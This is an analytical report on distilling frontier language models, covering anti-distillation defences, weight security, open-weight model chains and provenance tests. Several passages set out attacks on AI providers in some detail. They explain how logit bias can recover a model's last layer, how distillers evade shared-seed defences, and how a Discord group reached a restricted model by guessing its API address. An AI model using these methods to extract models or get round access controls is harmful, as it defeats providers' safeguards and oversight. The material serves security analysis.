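Ma and colleagues tested distillers who adapt. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the student models even worse, and so did giving extra weight to key steps. This seems to conflict with Javaheri and colleagues, who argue that defences based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rephrases it. But the paraphrasing tool Ma and colleagues used dates from 2021 and tended to destroy the structure of the reasoning. A distiller today would use a capable language model, or discard the trace and reconstruct one from the correct answer, as Shen and colleagues did. Ma and colleagues also studied mainly supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it isn't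 known whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning.

The same rewriting method can add a watermark, a hidden sign that shows where a student's training data came from. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret association between two phrases into 10% of the traces, then gave the student the first phrase and checked whether it produced the second. With 20 test prompts, they detected the watermark in 99% to 100% of trials on three students, with false alarms in at most 2%. A watermark could give a provider evidence that its answers reached the student, which traffic records can't, but it doesn't prevent distillation. Honest customers would also find the inserted phrases in some of their traces.

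### Making extra accounts less useful

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the quality of answers unchanged and is meant to make using many accounts pointless. A language model's choice of tokens depends on a random seed, and normally every request gets its own. Under this defence, the provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and derives the seed from the group and from how many prompts in that group the account has already sent. The first prompt in a group therefore gets the same seed on every account, the second gets another shared seed, and so on.

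A customer with one account notices nothing, because every answer still has its usual probability and successive answers remain independent. A distiller who asks similar questions from many accounts gets similar answers, which add little to the training data. In the simplest case, with no prompts, 50 accounts that each make 20,000 requests all receive the same 20,000 outputs. The theoretical limit on the student's error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so it would be about seven times as large as with a million different outputs.

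The team used a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights as the teacher.

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama (8 billion weights) | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math (7 billion) | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, Llama (8 billion) | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math (7 billion) | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
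| Programming (HumanEval), Qwen (7 billion) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed between about a fifth and just under half of what the students would have gained. That is a good result for a method that doesn't reduce the quality of ordinary customers' answers, but the design of the experiment favoured the defence. The training set contained ten versions of each question, and the software usually gave all ten the same seed. A distiller could send all ten versions through one account, where the answers would be independent, and use other accounts for other questions. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of evasion, and say that the defence may be less effective against a distiller who asks about many subjects. Researchers who use many accounts to evaluate a model would also get less varied answers, so the team recommends giving them separate access.

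### Degrading answers in secret

The advisory's most controversial recommendation is to give distillers worse answers without telling them. According to Help Net Security, a provider can limit the depth of the model's reasoning, vary its style or send a suspected distiller's requests to a weaker model. If the provider has confirmed the distillation, it can alter the answers themselves.

Reports on the advisory differ on how sure a provider should be before altering answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the advice covers requests that the provider has identified as malicious with high confidence, while ExecutiveGov describes it as covering "suspected" attempts. The difference matters because distillers are rare among a provider's customers. If 25,000 of ten million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly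 flags one honest account in 200 would flag 23,750 distillers and almost 50,000 honest customers. For honest customers to make up less than 5% of those flagged, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 8,000.

Secretly degrading a suspected distiller's answers does more harm than closing the account if the suspicion is wrong. A customer who loses an account knows it and can appeal, but one who receives subtly worse code may put it into use. People who reach the model through a reseller could also be harmed, even if they aren't distilling. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude, those customers would also receive the degraded answers. Outside researchers who send thousands of test prompts can look like distillers, and secret changes would invalidate their results.

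Providers may prefer feeding distillers bad data to banning them, because banned distillers know to change accounts, whereas bad data wastes their money and may spoil their model. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. The usual data filters also remove wrong mathematical answers and faulty programs. Sabotage would therefore work best on answers that are hard to check, but honest customers who received those answers would also be least likely to notice the damage.

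Reports that Claude Fable 5 already degrades answers in this way are unconfirmed. Javaheri and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's system card for the model, describe a different safeguard, which prevents Fable from answering cybersecurity queries. They consider this a sensible trade-off because it covers one dangerous field and reportedly frustrated Zhipu's campaign. The safeguard also blocks people who need the same knowledge to defend networks, though when Fable refuses, they at least know to look for help elsewhere.

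### Why a useful answer is hard to protect

All of these defences are difficult because customers and distillers want the same thing from an answer. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. If the provider leaves out steps, the proof becomes harder for a distiller to train on but also harder for the mathematician to understand. Competition limits how far a provider can go, because customers can move to a rival whose model is less protected and more helpful.

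Account controls also stop working once an answer has left the provider's servers. An honest customer who sells old transcripts to a data vendor, such as the vendors that allegedly supplied SenseTime, generates no suspicious traffic. To spoil those transcripts in advance, the provider would have to degrade everyone's answers. Shared seeds would still apply to transcripts gathered from many customers, but they would offer little protection if those customers had asked different questions. A watermark could survive the sale and show that a student model had been trained on the provider's answers, but not who had supplied them.

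Defences can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a higher price alone is unlikely to deter a large company. A defence that forced the distiller to buy three times as many answers would raise the price of an R1-sized set from about $80,000 to $240,000, still less than a tenth of what it cost to train Olmo 3. Delay may matter more, especially if a provider can interrupt a campaign early enough that the distiller goes several months without a new model's answers. A provider could protect a model completely only by keeping it off the market and giving up the revenue that pays for its development.

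## What weight security still protects

Keeping a model off the market protects it only if nobody steals the weights. Once the developer starts selling access, a competitor can use distillation to learn some of the model's abilities from its answers, however well the developer guards the weights. But distillation is slow and partial, and it can't begin until access is on sale, whereas a thief gets the whole model, possibly on the day training ends.

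### Theft, distillation and release compared

| | Theft of the weights | API distillation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | An exact copy | A different model with some of the teacher's abilities | An exact copy of whatever the developer publishes |
| Delay | None, if the theft happens as soon as training ends | Weeks or months after sales begin | None after publication |
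| Money and compute | The cost of the break-in, plus hardware to run the model | The price of the answers, a base model and chips to train it | Hardware to run the model |
| Who can do it | States, skilled criminals and disloyal insiders | Organisations that can train models | Anyone |
| Can the developer detect or stop it? | It may detect the break-in but can't control the copy | It can detect large campaigns and slow them down | It can't see or control how people use the copies |
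| Can the developer undo it? | No | It can cut off access, but the distiller keeps the answers and the student | No |

A developer that sells access can still withdraw a model, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 in June 2026. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* recounts that the US government had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic could not have disabled the models if their weights had been on other people's computers, whether through theft or open release.

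Stolen weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the non-profit Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, while the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's largest. A criminal who stole a model of this size would have to rent a small data centre. A distiller can train a student model small enough to run on cheap hardware, though a smaller student will learn less.

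### What the answers leave out

Someone who steals the teacher model's weights can remove its safeguards, train it further, and read its logits and full reasoning, none of which a distiller can do with only the teacher's text. The thief can also distil the stolen copy into smaller models without usage limits or the risk of a ban. Stolen weights are therefore a better source for distillation than an API.

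Customers also learn little from a model's answers about how the developer made it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the models' size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Customers can't work out from the answers which data Anthropic discarded or which experiments failed, and the weights don't contain this information either. A thief gets one finished model and has to do their own research to build a successor from scratch. To keep its methods secret, a developer has to protect its code, records and what its staff know, as well as the weights.

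Rare knowledge is hard to collect through an API because the distiller gets only what its prompts draw out. Suppose a piece of knowledge comes up in one of every ten million answers to ordinary prompts. A distiller who collects ten million answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing it, and a single example may not be enough to teach it to another model. A distiller who knows what to ask can get it straight away, so weight security mainly protects knowledge that outsiders don't suspect the model has.

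Kimi K3, which American agencies say learned from Claude, shows how uneven a follower's abilities can be. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Moonshot's list contained no serious mathematics tests and none on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The unevenness may reflect Moonshot's priorities as much as the limits of distillation.

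### How an API can reveal some of the weights

An API can also give away a small part of the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, **g**(*x*). Its last layer turns this list into a logit for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

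**z** = **W** **g**(*x*)

The matrix **W** holds the last layer's weights. The vocabulary size, *l*, is much larger than the model's width, *h*. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion weights has *l* = 32,000 and *h* = 4,096. If an outsider collects that model's logits for 5,000 random prompts, only 4,096 of the results will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. The outsider can therefore find *h* by counting the independent results. A standard decomposition of the same results then gives **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

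OpenAI's API didn't return all the logits. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, token *r*. If *y* is the logarithm that the API returns, the difference between the original logits is:

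*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*

With a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes about 8,000 requests for each prompt. Attacking a model as wide as the LLaMA example would take about 33 million requests in all, but each is so short that the total cost is small. Recovering the last layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the width, and estimated that recovering the layer would cost up to $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

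OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), based on research done at about the same time, estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the LLaMA example it has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total, and in the version with 65 billion weights it makes up 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going deeper, because the earlier layers are not linear, so the algebra no longer works. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does.

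OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, which inconvenienced customers who used the affected features. The paper suggests several defenses, including removing the bias feature or refusing requests that combine it with probabilities. Refusing those requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't end it, because slower versions work without probabilities. Distillation doesn't depend on such features, so removing them doesn't stop it.

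### A simple model of the delay

The time between a model's completion and the appearance of a student distilled from it has three parts:

lag = (completion to public sale) + (collecting answers) + (training the student)

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumptions that a thief takes the weights on the day training ends, and that an open release happens on the day the developer would otherwise have started selling access.

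| Route | Wait for sale or release | Collecting | Training | Total after completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Open release | 2 months | 0 months | 0 months | 2 months |
| Distillation | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |

On these numbers, preventing theft delays a rival by six months, after which distillation gives it only some of the model's abilities. A thief who took the weights four months after the model's completion would be only two months ahead of a distiller, though with a better copy. Weight security is therefore most valuable just after training ends. If defences tripled the time needed to collect answers, the distiller would finish eight months after the model's completion instead of six. Each month the developer waits before selling access would add another month.

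The wait before sale can be longer than two months. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although this may not have been the final version. Selected partners got access on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June, three and a half months after staff began using Mythos.

But collecting a model's answers and training on them may take much less than four months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, who had tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills, suggested Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven. Opus 4.8 went on sale in late May, and GLM-5.2 came out about three weeks later. If the researchers are right, Z.ai collected the Opus 4.8 answers and trained on them within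 those three weeks.

Three weeks is enough for a last round of fine-tuning but hardly enough to train the underlying model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 about as good as the older Opus 4.6 at short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 at long simulated attacks. Most of its cyber ability can therefore be explained without Opus 4.8.

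### The measured lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which it would have matched the best closed model. This test is generous, because the open model counts as matching if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark results. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher gives a lag of six months.

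Other estimates are similar. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found six to seven in October.

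These figures measure how quickly abilities spread by all routes together. Open-weight developers also do their own research, read published papers and use more and more compute. scaling01 adds that catching up is easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown which directions work, and that followers can tune their models to popular benchmarks.

The history of the lag shows no obvious effect of distillation either. Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap was slightly wider in 2026, when the largest alleged campaigns took place. Distillation may still have helped, since the gap might have widened further without it. The illustrative student in the table above also appears four months after public sale, but the match with Epoch's figure is a coincidence.

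Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The second matters here because Epoch counts from the date of release. If closed models are ready two months before they go on sale, an open-weight model that is four months behind the public frontier is six months behind what developers have internally.

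All these estimates also measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now. A theft would eliminate the time followers still need to reach the leaders' current ability. scaling01 estimated this time for Mythos Preview in July by extending past trends. On the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, a Chinese model would match its general ability in late December 2026, almost nine months after partners got access. On the trend for all Chinese developers, it would take 11 months. The uncertainty ranges run from about six and a half months to more than 14, and even the lowest value is well above Epoch's four-month average. By this estimate, someone who stole Mythos Preview in April could have saved most of a year.

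### Models kept internal or sold to a few customers

Weight security matters most for models that the public can't query, because a distiller can collect few of their answers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including Apple, Broadcom and Mozilla. Fortune (2026) reports that the project's stated aim was to prevent devastating cyberattacks on targets such as banks, power grids and hospitals. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic again limited access with Mythos 5, released in June, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

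Secure weights don't guarantee that only the chosen partners can use a restricted model. In early April, members of a private Discord group got into Mythos Preview without the weights, using earlier leaks to guess the address for API requests, according to mtslive's *The Day After Mythos*. A distiller who found such an opening could collect answers until the developer closed it, so developers need to guard access to a restricted model as well as its weights. Transcripts stored by partners could also leak.

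OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserves its full cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. An ordinary customer who asks for an advanced attack gets a refusal, which is of no use to a distiller. A thief who took the weights would get the model without the classifiers that OpenAI runs around it, and could train away any remaining refusals. The gap between what a thief and a distiller could obtain is therefore especially large for these functions.

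Restricting access to a model protects less if the developer also sells a similar one. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 at 160. By selling Fable 5, Anthropic made nearly all of Mythos Preview's general ability available to distillers, although it tried to withhold the most dangerous skills. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model.

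Restricting access to a model can stop distillers from learning from it, but other developers can still reach the same ability by themselves. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than 11 weeks after Mythos 5. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on a test of exploiting them, against 78.0%. Z.ai credits its own post-training, which it has an interest in doing. But few people could query Mythos 5, so GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have learned much from it directly.

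For dangerous skills, even a temporary lead can be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In the illustrative model, defenders who got access as soon as the closed model was completed would have six months before a distilled student appeared and two months before an open release, but no time if someone stole the weights immediately.

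The obvious objection to withholding a model is that it gives up revenue and public benefit. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among closed developers' backers that cheap open-weight models will become good enough for most work and turn AI models into a commodity. If that happens, closed developers will earn most of their profit from their newest models, which also have the strongest case for restriction. Developers can still use a withheld model in their own research, but that doesn't replace the lost sales.

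Restricting a model also hurts the public. A hospital or small software project outside Project Glasswing can't use Mythos 5 to find its own weaknesses, though it may later face attackers with an equally capable model. These losses grow the longer the restriction lasts, while the protection ends as soon as someone else reaches the same ability. Reserving only the most dangerous functions, as OpenAI does with Astra, takes much less away from customers than withholding a whole model, but it leaves everything else open to distillation.

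## Open-weight models trained on closed-model outputs

Distillation gives one more company some of the teacher model's abilities. If that company publishes the student model's weights, anyone can download a model with those abilities, and other developers can use it to train their own. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu of distilling Claude, and all four publish the weights of many of their models.

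### From a closed model to a download

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, traces a route from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones through alleged distillation, and then into models and products that Western companies build legally. Sequoia has a reason to stress the route's importance, because it wants American developers to sell other companies the right to train on their models, but most of the steps are easy to illustrate.

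| Step | Example | What it takes | Technical defences the closed model's provider still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a student on a closed model's answers | Claude to Kimi, as Anthropic alleges | Many accounts, a base model, chips and a skilled team | Bans, hidden reasoning, altered answers |
| The laboratory publishes the student's weights | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 | A decision to publish | None |
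| Another company trains the published model further | Cursor turns Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5 | A download, training tasks and chips | None |
| Another company trains a new model on the published model's answers | Thinking Machines uses Kimi K2.5 for Inkling | A base model, chips and a skilled team, but no false accounts | None |
| Someone runs a copy | Any user of a downloaded model | A download and suitable hardware | None |

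If Anthropic bans Moonshot's accounts after Kimi is published, the ban may keep Moonshot from improving its next model, but it doesn't affect the copies already in circulation. People who run Kimi on their own computers never accepted Anthropic's terms, and their prompts never reach its servers, so Anthropic can't ban them.

A developer that releases a student model's weights also loses control of the model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes how Z.ai screens requests and monitors the model's reasoning on its own platform. Lambert, who wrote the article, thinks such measures barely matter once the weights are public. People who download GLM models can run them without a commercial provider, as Axios noted of the earlier GLM-5.2.

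Running a published model can still be expensive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the full version of Inkling needs at least two terabytes of GPU memory, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, or four of Nvidia's B300 chips. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 takes up about three gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The hardware needed for a given level of performance tends to shrink with time. According to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of leading models within a year.

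Changing a model takes little effort for someone with access to the necessary chips. To demonstrate its fine-tuning service, Thinking Machines Lab had the model Inkling write and run a job to train itself to avoid the letter "e". The job took about 27 minutes and did not require repeating the pretraining. Avoiding a letter is a trivial skill, though, and teaching a useful one would require good examples or tasks.

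Developers now make such adaptations mostly from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital cites a report by ATOM, which found that the share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This share counts adaptations, many of which may have few users, so it doesn't measure how many people depend on Qwen.

A downloaded copy also does not change unless somebody trains it further. Sequoia expects that if Chinese companies stopped publishing models, products built on their existing ones would keep working but gradually fall behind. A closed provider that cuts off distillers could therefore slow the development of later open models, to the extent that those models depend on its outputs.

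### Why open models are convenient teachers

A developer who runs an open-weight teacher model can read and save its complete reasoning and its logits, which providers of closed models try to hide. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests just to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and most of the attempts failed. Access to the logits also makes on-policy distillation possible.

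With an open-weight teacher, the developer can also sample as much as its chips allow. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Through an API that charges $20 per million tokens, each attempt costs 20 cents and a correct solution costs about $20 on average, so 10,000 solutions would cost about $200,000. Collecting them would also take about a million requests, which the provider could notice. A developer running an open-weight teacher still pays for computing, but no provider can limit its attempts or close its account.

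Another advantage is that the developer can change the teacher. The experiments by Xiaomi and Peking University showed how much it can help if teacher and student started from the same model. A developer with open weights can create such a teacher, whereas a closed API offers only the models its provider chooses to sell. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil because people can modify them.

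Licences often permit distillation explicitly. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive in common use, and invited users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also allowed customers to train other models on answers from its paid API, which the leading American providers forbid for competing models. Thinking Machines published Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive. Some licences are less simple. Digital Applied's (2026) guide to Kimi K2.5 says the model's modified MIT licence raised a question about how Cursor should credit Moonshot, and that nobody had publicly resolved it by May.

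The main drawback of distilling from open-weight models is that the best of them are weaker than the best closed models. In the app-errand experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, for example, the larger student completed about twice as many errands after learning from the closed GPT-5.6 Luna as from a medium-sized open model. A laboratory that wants the newest skills still has a reason to distil a closed model, even if it uses open ones for most of its training.

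If Anthropic is right that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, secretly relayed some customers' requests to Claude, a company that paid for Kimi's answers and trained on them may have distilled Claude without knowing it. The company could have avoided this by running Kimi's published weights itself.

### R1's descendants

DeepSeek itself published the first models distilled from R1, six student models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models. The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* describes these base models as widely used in the research community, which probably made the students easier to adopt.

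Researchers quickly built on R1's student models. DeepCoder's developers used reinforcement learning to improve the 14-billion-weight student's programming. Allouah and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight student to teach a small Llama model, which passed some of R1's reasoning from an Alibaba design to a Meta design. Others published large collections of R1's solutions, so later developers could train on R1's reasoning without running R1 or any of its students.

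OpenAI suspects that R1 was derived from its own models, while DeepSeek denies copying their reasoning. R1's descendants are good evidence of how far an open model's abilities can spread, but they don't show that those abilities came from OpenAI. If OpenAI is right, the developers of these later models benefited from its work without needing an OpenAI account.

### Kimi K2.5 and Inkling

In a more recent case, an American model derives from a Chinese one. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot says it published the finished model's weights so that researchers and developers could "explore, refine, and deploy" it. At least two American companies did so in different ways.

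Cursor, which makes programming software, trained Kimi K2.5 further to make its Composer models. Digital Applied quotes Cursor's statement that both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5's published weights. Both models therefore started with everything Kimi K2.5 had learned, including in pretraining, before Cursor's training changed them.

Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 only as a teacher. Its own model, Inkling, was released on 15 July 2026 and has 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active per token. The lab says it trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Post-training then began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". SFT took a small fraction of the computing, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, compared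 with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

The launch page gives scores for both Inkling and Kimi K2.5 on 18 measures of ability, and Inkling is ahead on 15. The scores come from the company's own tests, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, or a model's own developer. The table shows some of these measures, including all three on which Kimi did better.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 95.8% | 97.1% |
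| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| Very hard academic questions, with tools (HLE) | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Questions about images (MMMU Pro) | 75.0% | 73.5% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 51.3% | 63.8% |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 70.2% | 79.8% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 36.9% | 43.9% |

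These scores don't show how much Kimi's examples affected Inkling's performance. Thinking Machines doesn't say how many examples Kimi generated, what they covered or which other open models contributed. The small share of computing isn't a reliable measure of the effect of Kimi's examples either, because a few early examples can make reinforcement learning much easier to start. To measure that effect, the company would have had to train another version of Inkling without them.

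It is also unclear whether the chain began with Claude. Anthropic gave no dates for the exchanges it attributed to Moonshot in February, so some may have happened early enough to help train Kimi K2.5. The exchanges it reported in September took place after Kimi K2.5 was released. Inkling's developer has itself said that the model drew on Kimi, but the claim that Kimi drew on Claude is a competitor's accusation.

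Even the acknowledged part of this history is easy to miss. Thinking Machines used Kimi to help train Inkling and named Kimi on the launch page, but the model card lists only public, third-party and synthetic data.

### How to show a model's ancestry

A fine-tuned copy is fairly easy to identify if both sets of weights are public, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If **w** and **v** are the lists of weights from the same part of two models, their similarity is:

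*s* = (**w** · **v**) / (‖**w**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Identical lists score 1, and a lightly fine-tuned copy scores close to 1. For two separately trained models, the positive and negative products mostly cancel out, so a typical score for a part with 100 million weights would be around one in ten thousand. This comparison could identify a copy of Kimi, but it wouldn't show that Inkling was trained on Kimi's outputs, because distillation transfers no weights.

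People often start by asking a distilled model what it is. Lambert explains that some Chinese models call themselves Claude because a model trained on a teacher model's text learns groups of tokens that regularly appear together, which can include the teacher's descriptions of itself. He thinks this happens mainly when the distiller has extracted the teacher's reasoning.

A model that calls itself Claude may have been trained directly on Claude's answers, but it may also have learned to do so from chatbot transcripts on the web. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models trained directly on Claude's answers call themselves Claude when pressed, as do 20% of models that have only seen Claude's answers on the web. If the two groups are equally large, the chance that a model was trained directly on Claude's answers rises from 50% to 75% when it calls itself Claude. This is a reason to investigate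 the model, but it is well short of proof of direct distillation.

A model may also call itself Claude because it was trained on the answers of another model, such as Kimi, that sometimes does so. A developer might have bought transcripts from a data vendor without knowing which model wrote them, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that such purchases can include logs from legitimate users. If a request to a company's model secretly went to Claude, as Anthropic alleges of some requests to Moonshot and DeepSeek, the answer would reveal nothing about the company's own model. A model that never mentions Claude may still have learned from it, since a developer can easily delete the name from the training data.

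A better test would compare much more text. If a developer has published both its base model and the finished version, an outsider can measure how much post-training raised the probability of a suspected teacher's answers:

gain = average of [ln *p*(*y* | *x*) for the finished model − ln *p*(*y* | *x*) for the base model]

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is the suspected teacher's answer. The outsider would calculate the gain for Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models, and see whether one stood out. Comparing with the base model helps exclude anything the model had already learned from the web during pretraining.

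Even a clear result would have other explanations. Two models can resemble each other because both learned from the same third model. They may also have trained on similar tasks, since Interconnects reports that American data companies have begun selling training environments to Chinese laboratories. Reinforcement learning can also reduce a real resemblance. Thinking Machines Lab found that Inkling's reasoning became terser and dropped some of its grammar during training, although the training did not reward this. A test based on style could therefore miss a teacher model if the student went through 30 million rounds of reinforcement learning after learning from the teacher's examples.

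The strongest evidence that a student was trained on a closed model's answers would be a statement from its developer, or a watermark in the student combined with the provider's account records. Researchers often disclose that they used a closed teacher, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong team did when it trained a version of Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1. For almost all the flagship models of the accused Chinese companies, training on closed models' answers remains an allegation. In its September report, Anthropic names particular student models for Alibaba but says only that Moonshot and DeepSeek collected Claude's answers for training.

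### Whether capability fades or grows along the chain

A copy of a copy usually gets worse, but a distilled model is more than a copy because its developer adds its own training. A simple formula shows how the two effects compete:

student's score = *r* × teacher's score + *g*

Here *r* is the share of the teacher's score that the student keeps, and *g* is the number of points its developer adds. Suppose the original teacher scores 80 and each student keeps 90% of its own teacher's score. If every developer adds five points, the score falls to 77, then 74, then 72 over three generations. If every developer adds ten, it rises to 82, then 84, then 85. The first student loses eight points in copying, so it surpasses its teacher only if its developer adds more than eight.

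A later model in a chain can be stronger than an earlier one, as Inkling's lead over Kimi K2.5 and DeepCoder's improvement through reinforcement learning show. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling's reasoning scores kept rising throughout reinforcement learning, with each doubling of the amount of training adding about the same number of points.

A model's size can matter more than its place in a chain of distillation. The small Llama model did about as well after training on outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as it did after training on outputs from closed commercial models. The extra round of distillation did no visible harm, though the Llama model may have been too weak to benefit from a better teacher.

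Errors are more likely to accumulate where answers are hard to check. If each round of copying corrupts 2% of the facts that are still correct, about 6% will be wrong after three rounds and 18% after ten. In mathematics and programming, a developer can remove many of these errors after each round by checking the final answer or running the program. Facts about the world are harder to check automatically, but a student model with its own pretraining gets most of its factual knowledge from that pretraining, which may be why Inkling could outscore Kimi on factual questions.

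Safeguards can also be lost in distillation, since they depend on each developer's training. In one adversarial test, Inkling refused 78.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 54.1% for Kimi. Hidden traits spread most easily between models with the same starting weights, so fine-tuned copies of one model are more exposed to them than a chain of separately pretrained models. Leaked benchmark answers can also pass through text, so a higher score doesn't always mean the model is more capable.

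### What a published model can do

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's October 2026 tests of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model. Epoch AI gave the model information about security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.

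That price excludes most of the team's spending on Firefox, which totaled more than $100,000 including preparation and earlier tests. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about as much on them. Mozilla has since fixed a separate flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions relied on. Ament and colleagues presented the work as a security exercise and triggered no safeguards or refusals from any company that hosted the model for them, including Z.ai.

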